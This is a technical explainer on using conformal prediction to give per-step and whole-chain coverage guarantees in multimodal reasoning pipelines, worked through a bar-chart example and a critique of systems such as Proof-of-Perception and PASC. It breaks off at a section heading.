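# Conformal prediction for stepwise reliability guarantees in multimodal reasoning pipelines

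## How conformal prediction works and what a multimodal pipeline is

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's single guess into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90% of the time. It works with any predictive model and assumes very little about the data. A multimodal reasoning pipeline answers a question about one or more images by chaining smaller operations. Perception operations read text, find objects, or read values off a chart, while logic operations compare, add, or combine the results. Researchers have started to apply conformal prediction to these pipelines because any step can fail, and the final answer alone doesn't show which one did.

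Each operation in a pipeline is a step. The steps form a reasoning graph, a directed graph without cycles in which arrows run from each step to the steps that use its output. *Proof-of-Perception* (Fayyazi and Akrami, 2026) builds pipelines of this kind. A multimodal large language model, which takes images as well as text as input, plans the graph, calls outside tools such as text recognisers and chart parsers for perception, and does the logic itself.

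### A chart question in four steps

Given a bar chart of a company's yearly sales, a pipeline can answer the question "how much higher were sales in 2021 than in 2019?" in four steps. It reads the year labels under the bars, locates the bars for 2019 and 2021, reads the value of each against the axis, and subtracts. If sales were 40 million in 2019 and 55 million in 2021, the right answer is 15 million.

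Suppose a smudge makes the last digit under the 2018 bar look like a 9, so the label step returns "2019". The locating step takes the first bar with that label, the value step correctly reads that bar as 31 million, and the subtraction correctly gives 55 − 31 = 24. Three of the four steps handled their inputs correctly, but the answer is 9 million too high and the working behind it looks plausible.

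The pipeline loses information about uncertainty when one step hands its output to the next. The model behind the label step may have given "2019" a probability of 0.58 and "2018" a probability of 0.31, but it passed on only "2019". Fayyazi and Akrami argue that such single-valued intermediates (one string, one box, one chart value) let errors pass through a pipeline unnoticed, with later steps generating reasoning that fits the early mistake. Modest error rates also compound. If each of the four steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right in only about 81% of runs (0.95⁴).

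Passing the probabilities along would help if they were trustworthy. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) treats a network's output probabilities as a heuristic that may be overfit and isn't guaranteed to be reliable. Conformal prediction uses them only to rank the candidates, and controls the error rate using labelled examples that the model never saw in training.

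### From a score to a set

Conformal prediction grew out of Vladimir Vovk's work, as a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, on what makes a finite sequence, or one element of it, atypical. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik turned these ideas into a prediction method between 1996 and 1999. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer wrote the first book on it, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), and Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor". The original version refits the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a large neural network. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced split conformal prediction, which needs only one trained model and is now the most widely used version.

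Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score, a function $s(x, y)$ that measures how badly a candidate output $y$ fits an input $x$ according to the model. For a string, the score can be one minus the probability the model assigns to it. For a numeric value read from a chart, it can be the distance between the candidate and the model's estimate.

The other ingredient is a calibration set, $n$ labelled examples $(X_1, Y_1), \dots, (X_n, Y_n)$ kept out of training. Each example gets the score of its true output, $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$, so a large $S_i$ marks an example on which the model did badly. The user picks the allowed miss rate $\alpha$ (some papers write $\delta$), sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes as the threshold $\hat q$ the score at rank

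$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input $X_{n+1}$, the conformal set consists of every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold:

$$C(X_{n+1}) = \{\, y : s(X_{n+1}, y) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose this score is 0.85 for the label step. The step then keeps every string the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. For the smudged label, it keeps both "2019" and "2018", so the set includes the reading that leads to the correct answer. Suppose the value step is calibrated on charts of similar scale and its 90th smallest error is 3 million. An estimate of 41 million for the 2019 bar then becomes the interval from 38 to 44 million, which contains the true value of 40 million.

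If the calibration set is very small, $k$ can be larger than $n$. The threshold is then infinite and the conformal set contains every possible output, which meets the coverage guarantee but is useless in practice. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration examples for an allowed miss rate of 0.1, and at least 99 for a rate of 0.01.

### Why the coverage holds

Coverage is how often conformal sets contain the right value. The short proof that coverage is at least $1 - \alpha$ assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the $n$ calibration examples and the test example does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite population, which are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an exchangeable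 example of neither kind, in which two binary variables come out as (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each, and as (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. The variables depend on each other, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution.

The true output $Y_{n+1}$ lies in the conformal set exactly when its own score, $S_{n+1} = s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$, is at most $\hat q$. Training has already settled the function $s$ before calibration begins, so the scores inherit exchangeability from the data, a fact that *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) records as a lemma. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Then $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. It is at most the $k$-th smallest calibration score precisely when fewer than $k$ calibration scores lie below it, in other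 words when its rank among all $n+1$ scores is $k$ or lower. That happens for $k$ ranks out of $n+1$, and therefore

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

For $n = 99$ this is 90/100, so the coverage is exactly 90%. Rounding adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage, so the sets are barely more conservative than necessary. Ties between scores can only increase coverage.

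The proof also shows why the rank uses $n+1$ instead of $n$. The test example's score is one more draw from the same distribution as the $n$ calibration scores, so it has to be counted too. With 100 calibration scores and a 90% target, the rule picks the 91st smallest score, which gives a coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%. The 90th smallest would give 90/101, or 89.1%, which is below the target.

### What the 90% means

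The probability in the proof is an average over the random draws of the calibration set and the test input, so statisticians call the guarantee marginal. It does not mean that the interval from 38 to 44 million has a 90% chance of containing the height of this particular bar. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always cover the people in A and never those in B have 90% coverage overall. If A were charts exported cleanly from a spreadsheet and B were photographs of printed reports, the guarantee would be useless to someone who works only with photographs. Without further assumptions, no method can promise 90% coverage for every input.

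The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. If the scores were pure noise, the threshold would let through a random 90% or so of the candidates. A label step choosing among 20 possible years would then return about 18 of them and still have 90% coverage. A bad model therefore produces large sets without lowering coverage. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses this property to rate whole AI systems, since weaker systems get larger sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook calls the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method because it does not affect validity but almost entirely determines whether the sets are useful.

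The exchangeability assumption can fail. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an image system whose builders collect calibration pictures in the morning and run it in the afternoon, when the light is different and more people are eating lunch. The test picture then comes from a different distribution than the calibration pictures, so the step in the proof that makes all ranks equally likely no longer holds.

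A less obvious failure comes from using the calibration set twice. Suppose a developer compares two value readers on the calibration set, keeps the one with smaller errors, and computes its threshold from the same examples. The guarantee then no longer applies, as the textbook notes in an exercise. The chosen reader's calibration errors are small partly by luck, so they tend to understate its errors on new charts.

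### One calibration set is one draw

A team that builds a pipeline typically collects one calibration set, computes one threshold from it and keeps using that threshold. The threshold's long-run coverage is fixed, perhaps at 93%, perhaps at 86%. The guarantee applies only to the average coverage over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn.

Vovk worked out how far the number strays. For independent draws from one distribution, and scores without ties, the coverage of a given threshold follows a Beta distribution (a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1):

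$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n + 1 - l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor ,$$

with the brackets now rounding down. The reason is that only the ranks of the scores matter, so one can pretend that the scores are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage of a threshold is then simply the threshold itself, the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, and the Beta distribution describes exactly that.

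With $n = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $l$ is 5 and coverage follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 90.2%. The chance that coverage falls below 85% equals the chance that at least 46 of 50 uniform numbers land below 0.85, which is about 11%. So roughly one in nine teams with 50 calibration examples will have a pipeline step whose prediction sets miss the true answer more than 15% of the time, even if they apply the method correctly. The chance drops to about 6% with 99 examples and close to zero with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples and find that coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

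Raising the threshold lowers the risk that coverage falls short of the target, but it makes the prediction sets larger. With 99 calibration examples, using the 94th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th reduces the chance of coverage below 90% to about 6%. This calculation assumes independent draws. Exchangeability is enough to guarantee coverage on average over calibration sets, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note in the textbook that it does not ensure that the quantiles of the calibration scores are close to the true quantiles. Without that, no guarantee is possible for a single calibration set.

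### Errors that come in degrees

A conformal set either contains the right value or misses it, but many errors in a pipeline are matters of degree. If the target is the complete list of bars in a ten-bar chart, overlooking one bar and overlooking nine both count as a miss, although the first is a smaller failure. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such cases. It bounds the average of a loss that the user chooses, such as the share of true bars the detector leaves out, instead of the chance of a miss.

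The set-up has a dial $\lambda$ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, for example by letting in boxes with lower confidence. Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on calibration example $i$, $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ for the average of these losses, and $B$ for the largest loss possible. Conformal risk control picks

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{ \lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha \Big\},$$

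and the expected loss on the next example is then at most $\alpha$. The left-hand side is the average loss over all $n+1$ examples on the pessimistic assumption that the unseen one takes the worst value, $B$. A setting that passes this test would also pass if the real test loss stood in its place, and exchangeability does the rest, much as before. For $n = 99$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the condition works out as an average calibration loss of at most 9/99. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, that allows nine misses among the 99 calibration examples. The smallest threshold with nine misses is the 90th smallest score, so split conformal prediction is a special case.

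One of their tests used photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection, which has 80 object classes. They aimed to miss at most 10% of the classes present in a picture, on average. They calibrated on 4,000 images, tested on 1,000 others, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The share missed averaged 9.96%, just under the 10% limit, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

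The method assumes that losses are bounded, that a more cautious setting never incurs a larger loss, and that the most cautious setting always meets the target (*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, 2026). The share of missed objects meets these conditions, but the error rate among the answers a system chooses to give does not, because a stricter confidence cut-off may throw out more right answers than wrong ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed that the bound can fail by almost any amount for losses like this.

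*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee. The expected loss can exceed the target by at most a slack that depends on stability, which is how much the loss changes when one example is added to or removed from the calibration set. For general bounded losses and a finite grid of settings, the slack shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples.

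Learn Then Test, an earlier method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, drops the condition on the loss altogether and gives a different kind of guarantee. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the true average loss at setting $\lambda$. The method returns a setting $\hat\lambda$ with

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ (here a separate quantity from $\alpha$) is the tolerated chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. It speaks, in other words, to the team with one calibration set. The user lists a finite number of settings in advance and takes for each the hypothesis that its loss is too high, $R(\lambda) > \alpha$. The calibration data then yield a p-value for each hypothesis, a number that is rarely small if the hypothesis is true. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies one:

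$$p_\lambda = \exp\!\big(-2n\,(\alpha - \hat R_n(\lambda))^2\big) \quad \text{if } \hat R_n(\lambda) < \alpha, \text{ and } 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $m$ settings on the list, the user may adopt any whose p-value is at most $\delta / m$. Dividing by $m$ keeps the chance of even one wrongly approved setting below $\delta$.

Angelopoulos and Bates use it to control false alarms, again on COCO. They require that, with 90% probability over the random draw of calibration data, on average at most 10% of the object classes reported for a picture be absent from it. Conformal risk control cannot guarantee this directly, because a stricter cut-off does not always lower the share of false reports.

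A guarantee about one calibration draw needs more data than a guarantee about the average, and it also needs independent examples. With 1,000 calibration examples and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the observed loss must be at most 6.6% if one setting is tested and at most 4.1% if 100 are tested. With 99 examples, the Hoeffding p-value never falls below 0.138, so no setting passes even if the calibration set contains no errors. Sharper p-values loosen these requirements but don't remove the need for more data.

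### Which event to guarantee

All of these methods bound the probability of an event or the average of a loss, and the user chooses which event or loss. There are few options when a model only names the animal in a photograph, but many for the chart question.

The guarantee could cover a single step, such as the value step's interval containing the true height of the 2019 bar. It could cover all four steps succeeding in the same run, which is called joint coverage. Guaranteeing each step at 90% does not guarantee joint coverage at 90%. It could also cover the true difference falling within the range obtained by applying the subtraction to every height still under consideration. A designer could instead discard doubtful parts of the working and guarantee that the rest is sound, or calibrate only the final number, as Mouzouni does for systems that outsiders can query but not inspect.

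Calibrating the label step requires charts with labelled years, and calibrating the value step requires charts with known heights, while calibrating the final number requires only questions with known answers. However, a guarantee on the final number doesn't help find the smudged label. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, describes the risk as a mismatch between the event that a method certifies and the event on which the deployed system relies. Each local guarantee can be valid while the user depends on something that none of them covers. We therefore need to decide which event the guarantee should describe before computing a threshold.

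## Calibrating every step separately

A designer who wants to know which step went wrong can give each step its own guarantee. In Proof-of-Perception, which Fayyazi and Akrami presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, every perception and logic step returns a conformal set instead of a single value. A set with several members shows that the step's result is uncertain and that extra computation there may be worthwhile. It also keeps the alternatives available until later evidence resolves the uncertainty.

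### Where pipelines go wrong

The approach helps only if many errors begin at identifiable steps and the rest of the pipeline could have succeeded with the right input. For questions about images, both conditions often hold. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest subjects, though people found them among the easiest. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos that present data, attributes 47.5% of 120 wrong answers from Gemini-3.1-Pro to perception and 0.8% to pure arithmetic. Another 42.5% are reasoning errors, mostly poor judgments about evidence, so certifying perception would not prevent a large share of the failures.

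*Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) reports that models rarely get a chart's labels wrong (1.4% at most) but often misread its values (19% to 40%, depending on the model). A misjudged bar height is therefore a much more common error than the smudged year in the running example.

In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) measured how much reading a diagram correctly helps models solve problems. They gave five models physics and geometry problems with diagrams, then replaced each diagram with a human-written description. With the description, each model solved between 33% and 58% of the geometry problems it had failed from the image. In physics, the share ranged from 7% for LLaMA-4 Maverick to 61% for Gemini-2.5 Flash. Correct perception lets models solve many problems they had failed, provided they can handle the remaining steps.

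Some evidence also supports splitting the work into explicit steps. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 443 chart questions to test whether models can extract the needed facts, solve the question from correct facts, and answer directly from the chart. In 23.0% of Qwen2.5's wrong direct answers and 13.3% of Molmo's, the model could extract the facts and solve the problem separately but failed when it had to do both at once.

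### The planner and its program

In Proof-of-Perception, the multimodal language model first writes a short program. The programming language has three instructions, which call a tool on a region of an image, fuse earlier results, or return an answer. For the chart question, the program might look like this (with illustrative names):

```
v1 = CALL_TOOL(text_reader, label_strip, "read the year labels")
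v2 = CALL_TOOL(detector, plot_area, "find the bars for 2019 and 2021")
v3 = CALL_TOOL(chart_parser, bars_in_v2, "read the height of each bar")
v4 = FUSE(v1, v2, v3, "subtract the 2019 value from the 2021 value")
RETURN(v4)
```

An interpreter turns the program into the reasoning graph. If the program is invalid, the system falls back on a single pass without tools, and the user gets an answer without prediction sets.

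Tool steps call external programs: a text recogniser, an object detector, a chart parser and a page-layout parser. The language model performs fusion steps itself, using a prompt that contains the question and the outputs of earlier steps. The subtraction above is a fusion step because the model reads the candidate heights as text and writes a difference, and no calculator applies the subtraction to every candidate.

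### A score for each type of step

Fayyazi and Akrami distinguish four types of step by what they return, namely text strings, boxes, chart numbers and logic outputs. For text and numbers, they suggest the scores from the running example, which are one minus the string's probability and the distance from the model's estimate. For boxes, they suggest

$$
s^{\text{box}}(x,z) = 1 - \mathrm{IoU}(z, \hat z),
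$$

where $z$ is a candidate box and $\hat z$ is the detector's top-scoring box. IoU, short for intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.

The choice of score determines which kinds of uncertainty a set can represent. Under the box score, a set contains the boxes that sufficiently overlap the detector's top-ranked box. This works well if the detector has found the right bar but drawn its edges loosely. If it has picked the neighbouring bar, the two boxes don't overlap, so the right box gets the worst possible score of 1 and any threshold below 1 excludes it. The number score is limited in a different way, because it gives an interval of the same width on every chart, whether the axis runs to 60 or to 60,000.

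These formulas are only examples. The system computes scores with a certificate head, a small neural network that takes the model's internal features for an input and a candidate. A trained head could learn to give two separate bars similar scores when the detector does not clearly favor either one. Logic steps have no formula, so their scores depend entirely on the head.

### Thresholds and capped sets

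Each type gets its own threshold, computed by split conformal prediction from 8,000 to 22,000 calibration steps, with an allowed miss rate of 10%. Some of these steps have true labels. For others, a teacher model supplies the label or the system infers it from the known final answer, so some of the labels treated as true are guesses.

Setting a separate threshold for each type of step keeps high coverage on an easy type from hiding low coverage on a hard one. The same thresholds also apply across questions, even though each question can produce a different program, so nobody has to collect calibration data for each new arrangement of steps.

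In practice the sets are smaller than the theory assumes. There are too many possible strings to score, so the system scores only candidates that the model generates. It then keeps at most five strings or three boxes, while numbers remain intervals. If the right string is not among the candidates, or ranks below fifth, it is left out even when its score is below the threshold. The proof of coverage applies to the full set, and shortening a set can only lower its coverage. A designer could fix this by giving an infinite score to every calibration example whose true output is missing from the shortened list. The threshold would then account for these omissions, but it would become infinite if they occurred in more than about 10% of calibration examples.

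### Accept, retry, expand or abort

After each step, a controller can accept the set, retry the step with a sharper crop or other tool settings, expand the graph with additional steps, or abort and return no answer. It chooses based on the size of the set, the step's type and threshold, the budget used so far, the question, and summaries of the step's inputs and of earlier results. The standard budget is 16 units per question. A tool call uses 1 unit, a high-resolution retry 2, and a fusion step 0.25.

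In the chart example, the label step returns both "2019" and "2018" for the smudged label. Suppose the controller retries with a sharper crop, and the recogniser now gives "2018" a probability of 0.93 and "2019" only 0.05. At the earlier cut-off of 0.15, the set shrinks to "2018", and the detector can pick the right bar for 2019. The controller could instead pass on both readings and save 2 units. A later step could then rule out "2019" for the smudged label, because the next bar is clearly labelled 2019 and a yearly chart has one bar per year.

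The interval for the 2019 bar is 38 to 44 million, as before. If the chart parser estimates 55 million for 2021, the interval for that bar is 52 to 58 million. Each interval contains the bar's true height, so the right answer of 15 million is still possible. But the best single estimates, 41 and 55 million, give a difference of 14 million, and a user who receives only one number will probably get 14 million. The run uses 5.25 units for three tool calls, one retry and one fusion step.

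The same method can fail silently. If the recogniser had given "2019" a probability of 0.97 and "2018" one of 0.01, the set would have contained only the wrong string. This would not have triggered a retry, because a confident and correct step also produces a set of one. A 90% target permits up to one miss in ten, and these misses can occur even when the recogniser is confident.

### Training the system

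Fayyazi and Akrami train the controller by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = -C_{\text{err}} - 0.05\, C_{\text{comp}},$$

where $C_{\text{err}}$ penalises wrong answers or missed coverage and $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the number of units spent. Actions that lead to a better reward than the recent average become more likely. If a wrong answer costs 1, a tool call pays for itself when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points, and a high-resolution retry when it raises it by more than 10.

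The complete training objective adds three other terms to the controller's. One rewards correct answers, another rewards programs that match reference programs where these exist, and the third trains the certificate heads with the loss

$$\max\{0,\; s(x, z^{\text{true}}) - \hat q - \epsilon\},$$

in which $\hat q$ is the threshold for that type of step and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance. It penalises true outputs whose scores lie well above the threshold. It does nothing to push wrong outputs up. A head that gave every candidate the same score would reduce this loss to zero, and its sets would then admit everything. Only the other parts of the objective discourage such a head, because bulky sets lead to worse answers and more spending.

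Training also includes a search for hard examples. Every two epochs (passes through the training data), the system freezes a copy of itself, which alters inputs by adding clutter, swapping fonts, warping text, inserting distracting boxes or shuffling panels. It keeps those that produce a wrong answer or a large nonconformity score. The system trains its live version on them and adds the hard steps to the calibration set, which then no longer represents ordinary inputs.

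### Accuracy and cost

The experiments use an open multimodal model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four baselines use the same backbone class and image resolution. The Direct baseline answers in one pass, M-CoT writes out its reasoning first, MM-ReAct alternates between thoughts and tool calls with fixed rules for retries, and ProgVLM writes tool programs but has no conformal sets. Fayyazi and Akrami also list two open-source agents from 2025 among the baselines, but their main results table has no column for either.

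| Benchmark | Measure | Direct | MM-ReAct | ProgVLM | Proof-of-Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | exact match | 69.8 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | F1 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
| InfographicVQA | exact match | 53.1 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 62.7 |
| ChartQA (questions written by people) | exact match | 78.4 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| MultiDoc2Dial (several related pages) | exact match | 57.4 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.1 |
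| TextCaps (image captions) | CIDEr | 117.2 | 129.4 | 130.1 | 136.0 |

Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference, F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, and CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles captions written by people. On the five question-answering benchmarks, Proof-of-Perception beats ProgVLM, the strongest baseline, by 2.7 to 3.8 points. The average numerical error on ChartQA falls from 5.8 to 4.2.

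It also uses fewer units than the other tool-using systems. On DocVQA it averages 11.2 units per question against 13.9 for ProgVLM, and on TextVQA 12.4 against 14.7. Capped at 12 units, it matches or beats the best baseline capped at 16 on every dataset. Raising the cap to 24 brings small gains on InfographicVQA and MultiDoc2Dial and almost none elsewhere. A direct answer uses only 0.25 units, however, so on DocVQA the system uses about 45 times as much to gain 8.8 points.

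### Removing the sets and the controller

A better score than ProgVLM's could come from any difference between the two systems, so Fayyazi and Akrami tested three altered versions of theirs. The first had no conformal sets, the second kept a set only for the final answer, and the third replaced the trained controller with a fixed rule that retries twice when confidence is low.

| Version | TextVQA F1 | TextVQA hallucination (%) | ChartQA exact match | ChartQA numerical error |
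|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9 | 9.3 | 87.8 | 4.2 |
| No sets | 69.8 | 14.8 | 84.6 | 5.6 |
| Set on the final answer only | 71.1 | 11.9 | 86.2 | 4.9 |
| Fixed rule as controller | 72.1 | 10.7 | 87.2 | 4.6 |

Without sets, the system performs almost exactly like ProgVLM, which scores 69.7 on TextVQA and 84.1 on ChartQA, so the gain comes from the sets and how the controller uses them. A set on the final answer alone recovers 1.3 of the 3.1 points lost on TextVQA and 1.6 of the 3.2 lost on ChartQA. A designer can therefore get roughly half the benefit by calibrating only the output, which requires no labels for individual steps. The remaining gain is the paper's best evidence for calibrating every step.

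The trained controller matters less for accuracy. Replacing it with a fixed rule lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on TextVQA and 0.6 on ChartQA, not far above the variation of about 0.4 points that the paper reports between training runs. The controller mainly reduces resource use, which rises by 18% under the fixed rule.

Later steps use the candidates in a step's set, and the controller responds to the set's size. The ablation can't separate these two uses because removing the set removes both. Fayyazi and Akrami credit the early warnings and the additional steps they trigger. One could test this by letting the controller use the full sets but passing only the top candidate from each step to later steps. If accuracy held up, the other candidates would be contributing little, and a good confidence score might work as well as the sets.

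### Measuring hallucination

Fayyazi and Akrami report that their system reduces hallucination by 27% to 45% relative to the strongest baseline, though the range in their results table is slightly narrower.

| Benchmark | ProgVLM (%) | Proof-of-Perception (%) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 11.9 | 7.1 | 40.3% |
| TextVQA | 15.1 | 9.3 | 38.4% |
| InfographicVQA | 21.3 | 14.1 | 33.8% |
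| MultiDoc2Dial | 14.1 | 10.2 | 27.7% |
| TextCaps | 16.9 | 11.5 | 32.0% |

The largest reduction is 40.3%. The reduction on DocVQA would be 44.1%, close to the stated upper end, if measured against MM-ReAct, which does worse than ProgVLM on all five benchmarks.

The definition of hallucination is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. An answer counts as hallucinated if no accepted evidence from the run supports it. For a text answer, some text or logic step must entail the claimed words. For a number, some chart interval must contain it, and for a box, some accepted box must overlap it with an IoU above 0.5. This test favors systems that return sets, because five candidate strings give an answer five chances of support and a baseline's single string gives it only one. Wider intervals also support more numbers, so a worse chart reader could score better. Part of the drop from 14.8% to 9.3%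 in the ablation may come from this advantage.

It is also unclear how the test applies to systems without tools. Direct and M-CoT run no text or chart steps, so by the stated definition all their answers should be unsupported. But the table lists a rate of only 17.9% for Direct on DocVQA, so some other procedure must have produced that figure.

Support is a weaker property than correctness. On DocVQA, 21.4% of the system's answers fail to match the reference exactly, but only 7.1% count as hallucinated, so at least 14.3% are inexact but supported (some may differ from the reference only in wording). The pipeline that read "2018" as "2019" would pass a support check because its evidence supports the wrong answer. A fairer comparison would check every system's answers against the same human transcription of the image. Until someone runs that comparison, the gains in exact match and the smaller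 numerical error on ChartQA are stronger evidence, since neither measure depends on how many candidates a system keeps.

### Choosing between tools by set size

*Seeing and Reasoning with Confidence* (Zhi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes SRICE, an earlier system that answers a question about an image along two paths, then keeps the answer with the lower uncertainty. One path uses a segmentation tool, which assigns each pixel to a type of object, and the other uses an object detector. On each path, the language model picks the region relevant to the question, looks at it alongside the full image, and answers.

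SRICE uses conformal prediction when it corrects the tools' outputs. The segmentation tool tends to label too many pixels as background, so SRICE computes a conformal set of labels for each pixel. If the set contains both background and at least one object, SRICE removes background and picks the most likely object. With a cut-off of 0.15, a pixel with a probability of 0.7 for background and 0.2 for bottle would be labelled bottle. This can recover an object that the tool missed, but the language model receives a single label instead of the set, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies to its input.

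SRICE widens each of the detector's boxes by a calibrated margin on each of its four sides. It allows a 2.5% miss rate per side, so the chance that any side falls short is at most 10% by the union bound (the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances). The guarantee covers only objects the detector finds.

SRICE chooses between the two answers using a different kind of set. At each word or word fragment, it counts how many of the language model's most likely options it takes to reach a total probability of 0.9, then averages the counts over the answer. Zhi and colleagues call this "quasi-conformal" and state that it carries no coverage guarantee, because the cut-off was not set using calibration data.

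On five benchmarks, SRICE raises the average accuracy of its base model, LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters, from 66.2% to 70.8%. Without conformal correction, a segmentation tool raises the average to 67.6% and a detection tool raises it to 68.4%. With correction, these averages rise to 69.8% and 69.5%. Choosing between the two answers by set size brings the average to 70.8%, one point more than the better of the two. When Zhi and colleagues used entropy instead, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, the average was 70.2%, 0.6 points lower than with set size.

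Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRouter*, use set size to decide how much input a model needs. Their system first labels the emotion in a spoken remark from the transcript alone. It adds the audio, and then the video, only while the conformal set still contains more than one emotion. This cuts running time by 67.9% to 94.5% compared with always using all three inputs, with about the same or better accuracy. However, the savings depend on tuning the miss rates. On one dataset of acted conversations, tuned rates cut running time by 94.2%, while a fixed miss rate of 10% cut it by only 15.7%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on the calibration data leaves the deployed system without a formal coverage guarantee.

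EmoRouter also shows that a prediction set can be small even when uncertainty is high. When the allowed miss rate is high, the threshold becomes strict and may exclude every emotion for a very ambiguous remark. The set is then empty, and the system stops and returns its best guess, as it would for a clear case.

### From covered steps to a covered answer

Proof-of-Perception keeps the allowed miss rate at 10%, and Fayyazi and Akrami measured coverage close to the 90% target for every type of step: 90.7% for text, 91.3% for boxes, 90.2% for chart numbers and 90.9% for logic. Shortening the sets evidently did little harm to coverage on these benchmarks. Coverage for boxes is a little high, given that 8,000 independent calibration examples should usually keep long-run coverage within 0.7 points of 90%. The mined hard examples may explain this because they push thresholds up.

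The set for the final answer contains the right answer in 88.6% of cases. Fayyazi and Akrami concede that this figure is "near-target but not theoretically guaranteed", although their paper's title includes the phrase "compositional conformal guarantees". They attribute the shortfall to composition, which can tighten the sets, and say the controller keeps coverage close to 90% by adding steps when uncertainty is high.

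The way they group the steps may also contribute. The final answer typically comes from a logic step, and the guarantee for logic steps is an average over all of them. Final steps depend on everything before them and are probably harder than most, so their coverage can fall below 90% while easier logic steps make up the difference. A separate threshold for final steps would address that part of the problem, but it would not ensure that all the steps behind an answer are covered in the same run. *ENCP* (2026), which calibrates agents that follow written directions through a building, points out that calibrating single steps gives no guarantee for the whole route.

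## Calibrating the whole chain with one score

A user who relies on the steps behind an answer needs all of them to be right in the same run. Kotte designed PASC, a method for text pipelines published in May 2026, to calibrate for this event directly. It reduces each run to one score and applies ordinary split conformal prediction to that score.

### The maximum over steps

Suppose a pipeline has $K$ steps, and let $s_j$ be the nonconformity score of the true output of step $j$. If all steps share one threshold $q$, then

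$$
s_1 \le q,\ \dots,\ s_K \le q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_j s_j \le q .
$$

A developer takes the largest of the $K$ scores in each calibration run and computes the threshold $\hat q$ from these maxima by the usual rank rule. On a new input, each step keeps the candidates that score at most $\hat q$. All $K$ sets contain the true output exactly when the new run's maximum is at most $\hat q$, which happens with probability at least $1-\alpha$ by the proof for a single score.

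The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the proof only requires the runs to be exchangeable, which makes their maximum scores exchangeable too. If a blurred photograph spoils both the label and the location of a bar, it raises one maximum and counts as one failure. The union bound is often stricter than necessary because it must hold even if no two steps ever fail together. It also needs more data. For four steps and a joint miss rate of 10%, it allows each step a miss rate of 2.5%, so a finite threshold requires at least 39 calibration runs, compared with at least 9 when using the maximum.

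The number of steps can differ between questions because each run still produces one maximum score. But a ten-step program has more chances of a high score than a two-step program, so joint coverage will probably be below average for long programs and above average for short ones.

### Nine charts

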